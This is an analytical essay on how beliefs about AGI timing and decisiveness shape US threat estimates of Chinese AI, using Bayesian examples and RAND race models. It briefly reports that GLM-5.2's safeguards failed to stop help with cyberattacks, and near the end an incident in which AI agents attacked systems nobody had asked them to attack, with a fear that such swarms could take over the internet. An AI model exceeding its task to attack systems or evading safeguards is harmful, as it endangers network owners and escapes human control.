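# How beliefs about AGI shape estimates of the threat from rival AI programs

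## AGI, threat estimates and prior beliefs

A threat estimate is a judgment of how likely a rival is to gain a harmful capability, when, and with what consequences. In artificial intelligence, China is the rival that most concerns American officials. Their estimates depend partly on whether, and how soon, they think anyone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people on most cognitive tasks. Satellite images and benchmark scores cannot settle that question. Two analysts can agree on how good a Chinese model is and what it cost, but still disagree about the danger because one expects AGI within a few years and the other does not.

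At the end of 2026, the United States leads in AI, and three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest publicly available models. China is second, some months behind, and its companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, publish the best models that anyone can download.

### Two readings of GLM-5.2

In June 2026 Z.ai, a Beijing company also called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, run it and modify it. Chen and Soni reported for Reuters that it ranked fifth on the general leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and second on a ranking of models that build web pages, and that it cost roughly a sixth as much as the closed American models.

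Zhipu AI released its coding model during a dispute in Washington over limits on access to American AI models. *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) dates the launch to June 13, one day after Anthropic withdrew its most advanced public model, Claude Fable 5, to comply with a government directive against foreign users. The White House had also asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6. David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI czar, warned that such limits abandoned the strategy Trump had set out a year earlier, according to *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026).

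Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* presented two opposite views of what China's progress meant. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, thought it quite possible that Chinese developers had far better models in private, and called it "arrogant and foolish" for Americans to assume otherwise. Pukar Hamal, founder of SecurityPal AI, was much less worried because he thought China lacked the most advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model, while American companies had the most of both.

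These two claims can both be true. China could be too short of chips to overtake the United States and still hold an unreleased model good enough to do real damage to American networks. Neither man mentioned AGI, so it would be a mistake to say that a belief about AGI divided them. But neither said what would happen if China did catch up, so listeners have to rely on their own assumptions about that.

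Sacks saw AI development as a race that America must win. He placed GLM-5.2 just below Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and concluded that the country must not slow its own companies down. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that he drew the same lesson a month later from another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which had taken first place on the web-page ranking. Alarm about a rival's model can support different policies. Sacks used it to argue against regulation at home, while others have used it to argue for tighter controls on chips.

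### Two readings of DeepSeek R1

People were already using alarm in that other way in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that reasons step by step before it answers. The share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, fell about 17 percent. Two reactions published within days came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has criticized large language models for years.

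Both thought that R1 came close to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of the previous autumn, that China had not taken the lead, and that American companies would soon achieve the same savings. They disagreed about what would happen next.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", most likely in 2026 or 2027. Building it would take millions of chips, which American companies would certainly have. If China had them too, both countries would hold systems that speed up science and technology enormously, and China might direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would hold such systems, at least for a time, and that lead might last because AI can help to build better AI. The outcome would depend on China's access to chips, so Amodei concluded that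 DeepSeek's R1 had made export controls more important than they were a week earlier.

In *China just redefined the global AI race*, Marcus (2025) saw the United States and China converging on a tie, with new technical leads lasting months or even weeks. He expected neither to reach AGI by the end of 2027. Export controls had pushed Chinese engineers to do more with less, he argued, and might turn out to be "one of the worst backfires in history". Officials hoped to gain a lead of a few years, but he thought that reaching GPT-5 first would bring better boilerplate text, not military genius. Four days later, in *The 8 things most people missed about DeepSeek*, Marcus (2025) called DeepSeek's release a geopolitical wake-up call that did not directly bring AGI closer.

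Neither Amodei nor Marcus was disinterested. Amodei runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, and the policy he favored would hold DeepSeek back. Marcus had warned Biden administration officials in 2023 that chip controls might backfire, and had long expressed doubts about language models in public. These are reasons to check their arguments carefully, but they don't explain away the disagreement, because each man's position on the controls follows from his beliefs about AGI. Someone who accepted Amodei's views on when AGI would arrive and on leads in AI would have good reason to want the controls, while someone who accepted Marcus's would doubt that they served a purpose.

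### What AGI and transformative AI mean

The definition of AGI given above is one of several in use, and the differences matter more than they appear to. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes systems that reach human performance on a wide variety of tasks. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research institute with long ties to the US military, uses nearly the same words but adds superhuman performance, referring to "human-level or superhuman-level cognition." Amodei's essay on DeepSeek uses a much stricter definition, which requires systems to outperform almost all humans at almost all tasks.

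If AGI means AI that can do "a wide variety of tasks", the term could describe a system that writes, programs and analyzes as well as an ordinary office worker. If it means AI that is "smarter than almost all humans", it describes something closer to a Nobel laureate in every field at once, which would arrive later, if at all, and matter much more. Two people who forecast AGI for 2027 and 2035 may therefore agree about the technology and differ only in how they define AGI. A worse mistake, and an easy one to miss, is to combine the early date from the modest definition with the enormous consequences of the ambitious one, which produces a threat estimate that neither definition supports.

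People define AGI differently partly because they use the term for different purposes. A company needs a goal to build toward and a test its engineers could in principle pass. A defense planner cares about which jobs the machine can do, including whether it can find vulnerabilities in the power grid. There may also be no sharp line to define. Mitre and Predd call the threshold unknown and potentially unknowable, and CNAS warns that AGI might emerge in a way that is neither sudden nor observable. In that case, governments could argue for years over whether a rival already had it.

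Some writers avoid comparing AI with people by using the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes economies or military power on the scale of an industrial revolution, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. This definition is more useful for estimating threats because it concerns effects. But those effects take time to appear, so a model's test scores at release can't confirm that it is transformative.

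An AI system's impact does not depend only on how general it is. A system that could only break into computer networks, but did so better than any human team, might transform warfare without being general in any sense. A true AGI might also cost so much to run that few people used it. CNAS stresses that a state with AGI would still have to find valuable tasks that the system performs more cheaply than the alternatives.

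### What a threat estimate contains

Intelligence agencies write the formal estimates. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes one each year for Congress and the public, and also produces classified work for the president and the National Security Council. Think tanks, company executives and congressional witnesses write informal ones, often without calling them estimates. Readers include the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, and military planners, who must decide years ahead what to buy.

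A complete threat estimate covers capability, intent, timing and consequence. Of these, outsiders can measure capability best. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests AI models, examined GLM-5.2 soon after its release. CAISI (2026) found the model about level overall with GPT-5.2, from the previous December, and about level in hacking skills with Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and users who run it on their own machines can bypass the safeguards anyway. The evaluation is careful and useful, but it covers only capability, not what anyone in China intends to do with the model.

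Intent is harder to judge, partly because it is not obvious whose intent counts. Amodei thought DeepSeek's staff were curious researchers who wanted to make useful technology, and saw the danger in the government they answer to. Chan, in written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described national programs to put AI into factories, hospitals and schools, as well as military and security agencies that have long wanted AI for defense and attack. Both descriptions can be accurate, so anyone who bases an estimate on only one of them is choosing whose intent to count.

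Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said that his company could match Fable before the first quarter of 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews major models as they appear, wrote in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* that he would bet against this by the end of 2026. A founder has reasons to sound confident, so Mowshowitz's forecast is probably the better guide, though it is also one person's judgment.

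Estimates of the threat differ most on its consequences, for which there is also the least direct evidence. In its account of the GLM-5.2 debate, Axios reported that officials and lawmakers feared China could use powerful AI for surveillance, cyber operations and military decisions. None of those harms requires AGI, but Amodei fears that China might take a commanding lead in everything, which would require something like it.

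A third way to measure the stakes leaves out AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, defined the race as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, and told an audience that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). By that measure, R1 was a serious event, and could alarm even someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy. Chen and Soni cite a RAND study of web traffic in 135 countries, which found that Chinese language models' share of the global market rose from 3 to 13 percent in the two months after R1's release.

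### What a prior is

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. Everyone who interprets evidence has one, because evidence seldom fits only one explanation. GLM-5.2's high scores are what one would expect if Chinese researchers were closing the gap by their own discoveries, or if Z.ai had trained the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, a practice called distillation. Mowshowitz believes Z.ai did this, partly because GLM-5.2 often identifies itself as Claude. He argues that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks and common tasks than on unusual ones, so the scores would make the gap look smaller than it is. Since the scores fit both explanations, a reader also needs some view of how plausible each was beforehand.

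R1 was roughly what Amodei and Marcus had each expected. Amodei already believed that the cost of training a model of given quality fell about fourfold a year. He estimated that DeepSeek's V3, the model on which R1 was built, was also about half as good, in cost terms, as American models from a year earlier. Together, these two factors meant that a training cost one-eighth of theirs would be normal, and he thought the true saving was no larger. The release therefore gave him no reason to change his predicted dates for AGI. Marcus had predicted in March 2024 that many companies would reach the level of GPT-4, that prices would collapse and that nobody would hold a lasting advantage. He wrote that R1 had merely accelerated those trends.

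It would be unfair to call this prejudice, because both men had made their forecasts beforehand, and a forecast deserves some credit when an event bears it out. But an event that two rival forecasts both predict gives little reason to prefer one to the other, however dramatic it looks on the stock market. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, specifies how far a piece of evidence should move a prior belief.

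An analyst who leaves AGI out of an estimate is still making an assumption about it, namely that its probability is zero or close to it. Mitre and Predd accept AGI as a credible possibility partly for this reason, arguing that the opposite assumption would leave the country intellectually unprepared if AGI arrived. The harm from being unprepared is a reason to prepare, but it is not evidence about whether or when AGI will arrive.

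The fair objections to a prior are that its holder hides it or refuses to revise it, and neither applies to Mowshowitz. Before GLM-5.2, he had come to think that the gap between open models and the frontier was larger than people usually said, and growing. He wrote that the release reversed much of that belief, though he still thought GLM-5.2 "not especially close" to the frontier. He also wrote that each day without an impressive open model should move the estimate slightly back toward a larger gap. Because he explained his starting view and what changed it, readers can dispute his reasoning.

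### Three beliefs about AGI

Saying that someone "believes in AGI" can mean they think that it is possible, that it is near, or that reaching it first would matter greatly. People hold these separate beliefs in various combinations.

The least disputed of these beliefs among the people quoted here is that AGI is possible. Even Marcus, who is often taken for a general skeptic, ends his essay on R1 by saying that the country that best fosters innovation will win the race to AGI. He doubts that language models will lead to AGI and that it will arrive on the predicted dates.

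He and Amodei flatly disagree about whether AGI is near. The belief that it is near is also the one its holders have to revise as time passes. In January 2026, a year after his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei argued that world-transforming AI could be two years away, Semafor reported. That would be about the start of 2028, just after the window he had called most likely.

The belief that being first matters does not follow from either of the other two beliefs. CNAS assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging when it will come, and still finds that the country that built it would not automatically dominate. One can also believe that AGI is twenty years away and will be decisive when it comes, which is an argument for funding basic research but hardly for emergency measures this year. Amodei's claim was more guarded than the policy he drew from it. He said a durable American advantage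 was possible, and that it was unclear whether a world with only one AI power would last.

When people fail to separate these beliefs, they count evidence for one as evidence for all of them. R1 was good evidence that a Chinese company could match a recent American advance within months, but it revealed very little about when AGI would arrive. Marcus and Amodei drew opposite conclusions from it about whether being first matters. Marcus thought the speed of the imitation showed that technical leads no longer last. Amodei thought the speed was temporary, because the training method behind o1 and R1 was new and companies were still spending little on it, so several could afford to make the same gains at once. He expected fewer companies to keep up as the cost rose to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

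## How a belief about AGI changes the estimate: the arithmetic

Amodei and Marcus agreed on most of the facts about R1 and still disagreed about the danger. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Take one specific threat: by 2030, a rival builds transformative AI before the United States does and gains a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large and lasting that other countries can no longer resist or catch up. The probability of that threat is a product:

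P(transformative AI by 2030) × P(rival is first, given that it arrives) × P(lead is decisive, given that the rival is first)

The table gives two imaginary analysts' numbers. These, like all the probabilities assigned to Analysts A and B below, are illustrative.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2030 | 60% | 5% |
| Rival first | 30% | 30% |
| Lead decisive | 50% | 10% |
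| Threat estimate | 9% | 0.15% |
| Threat estimate if "rival first" rises to 45% | 13.5% | 0.225% |

A's estimate is sixty times B's, although they agree completely about how the rival is doing. A thinks transformative AI by 2030 is twelve times as likely as B does, and a decisive lead five times as likely.

Now suppose that a Chinese company releases an unexpectedly good model, and both analysts raise their probability that the rival will be first from 30 to 45 percent. They have taken the news equally seriously, and each threat estimate grows by half. But A's rises by 4.5 percentage points and B's by only 0.075, so a colleague might well conclude that B had ignored the news.

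### Thresholds for action

Officials have to decide whether an estimate is high enough to justify a costly measure. If export controls were certain to prevent the damage and cost a tenth as much as the damage itself, they would be worth having once the estimated probability of the threat passed 10 percent. Neither analyst would support them before the Chinese release, and only A would afterward.

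More news of the same kind, such as Chinese benchmark scores, will never persuade B. Even if B became certain that the rival would be first, the estimate would be 5% × 100% × 10%, or 0.5 percent. Persuading B requires an argument about when transformative AI will arrive or how long a lead would last. If the measure were much less burdensome and worth taking at 0.2 percent, the release would persuade B to support it, while A would have been in favor already.

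The formula covers only one threat, and B might worry more than A about others, such as cyberattacks using models that already exist. The probabilities can also depend on each other. For example, if American companies' advantage in chips is temporary, a rival is more likely to be first in 2030 than in 2027. The formula separates "the rival is first" from "the rival wins" because it is easy to assume that being first means winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the chance of a decisive advantage may be lower than it seems even for the country that develops AGI first.

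A single number can also hide disagreement. An analyst who multiplies 60, 30 and 5 percent gets 0.9 percent, and so does one who multiplies 6, 30 and 50 percent, but evidence that AGI is near should greatly alarm only the second. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, describes a real case from the years after 1945, when many Americans trying to predict the first Soviet atomic bomb settled on five years. Some may have meant five years to a working reactor and others five years to a test or a stockpile. People who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1949, the year the Soviets tested their first bomb.

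Some researchers doubt that such estimates should be given as a single probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, uses the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6, so reporting only one of those figures hides the uncertainty. An analyst who could not choose between A's numbers and B's would likewise have to report a range from 0.15 to 9 percent. That range would be honest but of little help to an official whose threshold was 1 percent, because it includes values on both sides of the threshold.

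### Bayes' rule and an ambiguous data center

So far, both analysts have known what the news meant, but news is often ambiguous. Suppose a satellite photographs a large new data center in China that no company has announced. A secret AGI program would need such a building, but so would an ordinary cloud business. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, and cites an estimate of some 500 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts. It also warns that some detection methods may not even distinguish a data center from other underground construction.

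Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A claim's odds after seeing the evidence equal its earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose both analysts think there is a 40 percent chance of seeing such a building if China has a secret AGI program and a 10 percent chance if it does not. The likelihood ratio is then 4.

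Analyst A starts with a 40 percent prior that the program exists, or odds of 2 to 3. The photograph raises the odds to 8 to 3, which is 73 percent. Analyst B starts at 2 percent, or 1 to 49, and ends at 4 to 49, which is 7.5 percent. Neither has made a mistake, but A now thinks the program probably exists and B still thinks it probably doesn't.

Their priors partly reflect their views of AGI. A, who thinks transformative AI is near and could be decisive, expects any capable government to be pursuing it. B thinks a government could find better uses for the money. So a belief about AGI can affect an estimate in two ways, through the probability the analyst gives to AGI arriving and through how the analyst interprets a photograph of a building.

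More evidence of the same strength would eventually bring the two analysts together, but not at first.

| Independent pieces of evidence | Analyst A | Analyst B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 2.0% | 38.0 |
| 1 | 72.7% | 7.5% | 65.2 |
| 2 | 91.4% | 24.6% | 66.8 |
| 3 | 97.7% | 56.6% | 41.1 |
| 4 | 99.4% | 83.9% | 15.5 |

The pieces of evidence have to be independent, so four photographs of the same building don't count as four pieces. Evidence about secret programs is scarce, so real analysts may work for years with only as much evidence as in the rows where the gap between the estimates is widest.

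Failing to find a program may be only weak evidence that none exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that nobody can fully rule out a hidden facility with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, though one that size would be hard to hide. It traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them and estimates that much of the rest is traceable, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for. If a search would miss a real program half the time, finding nothing lowers A's estimate only from 40 percent to 25 percent, and B's from 2 percent to 1 percent.

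### When the same evidence moves people apart

The data center moved both analysts' estimates in the same direction because they agreed on what it would mean. People whose beliefs move in the same direction can still end up further apart. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) distinguishes this case from polarization, in which beliefs move in opposite directions. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that polarization, which many psychologists had regarded as plainly irrational, can follow from correct reasoning.

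One example is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white, so he concludes that Jones is. The position on the board depends on both who is better and who is playing white, and Alice and Bob disagree about who is playing white.

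If only the disputed claim directly affects the evidence, two people who agree on how likely the evidence is when the claim is true and when it is false must update in the same direction. Their beliefs can move apart only if something else also directly affects the evidence and their priors about it differ. Jern and colleagues simulated three such arrangements with randomly chosen probabilities. Beliefs moved apart in about 5 to 12 percent of the trials, so the effect does not require highly unusual probabilities.

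A rival's public statements can work this way. In November 1947, nearly two years before the first Soviet test, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov hinted that the atomic bomb was no longer a secret. After the test, Gordin recounts, the Soviets kept quiet. It suited them to seem armed before they had the bomb and to hide it afterward until they had built a stockpile.

Suppose Chinese officials say they care about AI in factories and have no interest in AGI. If they are candid, there is an 80 percent chance they would say this when no secret program exists and a 20 percent chance when one does. If they bluff as the Soviets did, the chance is 30 percent when no program exists and 90 percent when one does. Both analysts accept those four figures, but A thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the officials are bluffing, and B thinks the chance is 10 percent.

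A thinks the statement is 83 percent likely if there is a program and 35 percent likely if there is not, so A's belief in the program rises from 40 to 61 percent. B puts those likelihoods at 27 and 75 percent, so B's belief falls from 2 to 0.7 percent. Bringing their estimates together would require evidence about whether the officials are bluffing, rather than a repetition of the statement.

Jern and colleagues also tested whether people reason this way. They recruited 417 people online, showed them how common each of four diseases was, and then gave them two contradictory test results for a patient. In one version, the earlier figures were a good reason to dismiss one result as an error and become surer of the first diagnosis. The researchers also asked some participants in that version which test was more likely to be right, and 43 percent of those asked became surer, compared with 22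 percent in a control group. The difference is real, but most people in that version still did not respond as they should have under the theory. The experiment therefore shows that people can polarize for good reasons, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

An analyst who becomes more worried when Chinese officials disclaim AGI must become less worried when they boast about it. With the figures above, a boast would lower A's estimate from 40 to 15 percent. An analyst who becomes more worried either way is not following Bayes' rule. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* states the general requirement that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, people's present opinion must match their own estimate of their future rational opinion, so they cannot rationally predict which way they will move. Dorst rejects those assumptions and argues that even predictable polarization can be rational. For an intelligence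 agency, the standard rule still seems safer, because an analyst who already knows that next month's evidence will be alarming has no need to look at it.

A and B can keep disagreeing because they start with different priors. A well-known theorem by Robert Aumann rules out lasting disagreement only among rational people who start with identical priors, know each other's conclusions, and know that they all know them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice.

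Such disagreements can persist even after long discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 study in which eleven people worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 spent eight weeks discussing the risk with eleven skeptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records. The worried group's median estimate of the probability fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, though each group could summarize the other's arguments well. They then looked for questions whose answers would change their minds, most of which would be resolved by 2030. The answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups.

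Both groups thought AI was about 90 percent likely to outperform people in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100. But the worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The study was about extinction and similar disasters, not China, and it can't show whether the participants were being rational or stubborn. It does suggest that a few productive discussions would not bring analysts like A and B to agreement.

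### When a rival's success shows that something is possible

In the first example, the Chinese release changed only the chance that the rival would be first. A rival's progress should usually count only in this way. But if the rival does something nobody has done before, it proves that the thing is possible, and everyone should then revise the chance that transformative AI will arrive at all.

Until August 1945, Gordin writes, the question was whether anyone could build an atomic bomb. Hiroshima showed that it could be done. Forecasters then had only to judge how hard it was and how capable the Soviets were, but their estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb still ranged from two years to never.

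The proof of concept came from OpenAI's o1, not DeepSeek's R1. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, a blog post from early 2025, contrasts the years OpenAI spent on the methods behind o1 with the four months or less that DeepSeek probably needed to reproduce them. It quotes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who thought OpenAI's proof of concept "did most of the heavy lifting" for DeepSeek because it showed which direction to pursue. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also wrote that it is relatively easy to copy something "that you know works".

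If DeepSeek had released a reasoning model before anyone else, the same scores would have been much stronger evidence that AGI is possible. Such a breakthrough should usually raise a skeptic's threat estimate by a larger factor than a believer's. Suppose that a Chinese laboratory demonstrated an ability that B had thought decades away, and B raised the chance of transformative AI by 2030 from 5 to 20 percent and the chance that the rival would be first from 30 to 45 percent. B's threat estimate would rise sixfold, from 0.15 to 0.9 percent. A already put the chance of transformative AI at 60 percent, so A could not even double that chance.

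### RAND's model of the race

The product formula holds the rival's chances fixed, but they depend partly on what each government chooses to do, which depends on what it expects the other to do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) presents a simple model of that choice.

Two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. That country receives a payoff W, and the other receives a smaller payoff S from adopting what its rival built. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control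 over the AI or war between great powers.

A country whose rival keeps to the baseline pace can therefore gain (0.5 − x) × (W − S) by accelerating, at a cost of c. Accelerating leaves it better off only if the gain exceeds the cost. With illustrative values of 100 for W, 20 for S and 0.2 for x, the gain is 24. The table shows what one country can expect to receive when the cost is 10 and when it is 40.

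| Cost of acceleration | Own pace | Rival at baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Baseline | 60 | 26 |
| 10 | Accelerated | 74 | 50 |
| 40 | Baseline | 60 | −4 |
| 40 | Accelerated | 44 | 20 |

When the cost is 10, each country gets more by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and receive 50 each, although each would receive 60 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to go slowly is worth little because each side would gain by breaking it.

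When the cost is 40, each country does best by matching the other, a situation game theorists call a coordination game. If both hold back, neither has a reason to change, but mistrust can also lead both to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) take a similar view of superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap*, describing the situation as a trust dilemma. In the table, the ratio of the gain to the cost is 60 percent, so a country should hold back only if it is more than 60 percent confident that its rival will too.

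In the model, the difference between W and S represents how decisive someone believes a lead would be. If the cost stays at 10 but the country in second place catches up quickly and receives 80 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating drops from 24 to 6, below the cost, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. Someone with Marcus's view of technical leads and someone with Amodei's could accept the same model and the same risks and still disagree about whether restraint is possible.

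A second version adds beliefs about timing. The countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, earning ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. The further off AGI seems, the more those returns matter. If the chance of AGI is 50 percent a round and racing for it has a net benefit of 14, a country will race unless the baseline pace brings in at least 14 more per round than acceleration does. If the chance is 5 percent, an advantage of less than 1 is enough to keep it from racing. But if accelerating also brings higher ordinary returns, a belief that AGI is distant gives no reason to slow down. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does, but the threat works only if each can detect what the other is doing, which hidden data centers make harder.

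Some of these results depend on assumptions that a skeptic would reject. Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI and assume that someone will certainly build it, so their one-round version leaves out Analyst B's main doubt. They also assume that the country in second place still benefits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes instead that a country in second place has no chance of control, and it gets the opposite result about risk. In its model, a greater shared danger widens the conditions under which racing is rational, because a slim chance of survival is better than none. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, finds that repeated play makes competition between the United States and China worse, though adding cumulative shared risks could create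 conditions for cooperation. These models can show what follows from a belief about AGI, but not whether the belief is right.

For a threat estimate, the model's most serious limitation is its assumption that both countries perceive the benefits and risks identically. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a possible moratorium on superintelligence, also leaves differing beliefs about the danger to future work. Under the payoffs in the table, a government that thinks the cost of acceleration is 10 will accelerate whatever its rival does. A rival that puts the cost at 40 will do better by accelerating too, if it knows this. Even if both put the cost at 40, they will race if each believes that the other puts it at 10. An American official who doubts that AGI is near may therefore still favor speed if that official thinks leaders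 in Beijing believe it is.

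## The view that AGI is near and a lead could be decisive

Several people who run AI companies or have advised presidents hold beliefs close to Analyst A's. They argue that AI will keep improving and start to do the work of AI researchers, that the gains will compound, and that whoever is ahead at that point will gain lasting power over everyone else. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives one of the fullest versions of this argument.

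### From better models to lasting power

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects it soon because of scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks. He wrote that AI had struggled with elementary school arithmetic three years earlier, and that some of the strongest engineers he knew now gave it almost all their coding. If progress continued at that rate, which he called uncertain, he expected AI to surpass people at essentially everything within a few years.

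AI was also speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models, and Amodei thought that one generation might build the next by itself within one or two years. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He can observe this directly at a leading laboratory, but he also has a commercial interest in its products.

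Faster research makes a lead worth more while it lasts, but does not by itself make it last longer. Suppose a Chinese program follows the same path as an American one, six months behind. At the ordinary pace of research, it is behind by half a year of progress. If automation makes research ten times faster in both countries, it is behind by five years' worth of progress at the ordinary pace. In both cases, it will have in June what the American program had in December.

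A lead can be decisive only if something holds the follower back. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, identifies computing power as the constraint. A company with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and once models do the research themselves, more chips also let it run more AI researchers. Amodei's essay describes a "runaway advantage", in which the leader might keep extending its lead. Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that countries such as India and Japan will never catch up with the two leaders if development stays this expensive and AI can rapidly improve itself. Segal adds that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, is "not a given".

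The leader might also use a short period of superiority to overpower everyone else. Amodei compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. He considers the objection that nuclear weapons would still deter an attack, and answers that AI might locate submarines, disable the satellites that detect launches, or manipulate the people who operate the weapons. He concedes that none of this may be feasible but says the stakes are too high to count on its being impossible. This is the most speculative step in the argument, and the threat estimate depends heavily on it.

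### What Aschenbrenner, Buchanan and Amodei have said

These ideas reached Washington before most of the evidence people now cite for them. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three beliefs became popular in policy circles after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would dominate.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, held all three. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible and argued that automated researchers could then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake, and Transformer recounts that he called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy. He then started a hedge fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centers, and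 Transformer put its size at more than $1.5 billion. The fund suggests that he believes what he wrote, but it also gives him a financial interest in the expansion he recommended.

Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* in March 2025 that he disliked the term AGI but expected systems that would fit it within a couple of years, probably during Trump's presidency. In *The AI Grand Bargain*, published later that year, Buchanan and Collins (2025) argued that the United States could lose its lead through shortages of electricity, hostility to foreign scientists and weak defenses against espionage. But they also argued that inventing a technology first is not enough to win, pointing out that Britain and France invented the tank but Germany was the first to master its use. Buchanan disclosed in the article that he advises Anthropic, so his agreement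 with Amodei is not entirely independent.

Amodei's policy recommendations have changed more than the beliefs behind them. In 2024 he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would build AI quickly, deny rivals the chips, and offer authoritarian states a share of the benefits if they liberalized. In January 2026 he still called any substantial slowing "untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. In September he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly.

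One reason he gave for the change was the acceleration since the summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines. In terms of RAND's model of the race, Amodei had raised his estimate of the cost of acceleration but still believed that the prize for being first was enormous.

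### How the view reads a rival's progress

In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. For anyone who expects transformative AI by 2028, as Anthropic does, that lead leaves very little room for error, though it would be comfortable in most industries. The company's example was Mythos Preview, its model that finds software vulnerabilities and combines them into attacks. If a Chinese laboratory had built it first, the Chinese government would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

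Chip smuggling looks equally serious. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which is possible because American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. By one analysis, Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic takes those figures as proof that China's progress depends on American chips, though a skeptic could take them as proof that China has little chance of winning. Anthropic concludes that closing the loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

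Anthropic interprets copying in a similar way. It sees copying as theft that helps its rivals keep up, whereas Marcus saw it as proof that leads don't last. On Anthropic's view, a small gap shows how much those rivals are taking and how far ahead American companies would be if the theft stopped.

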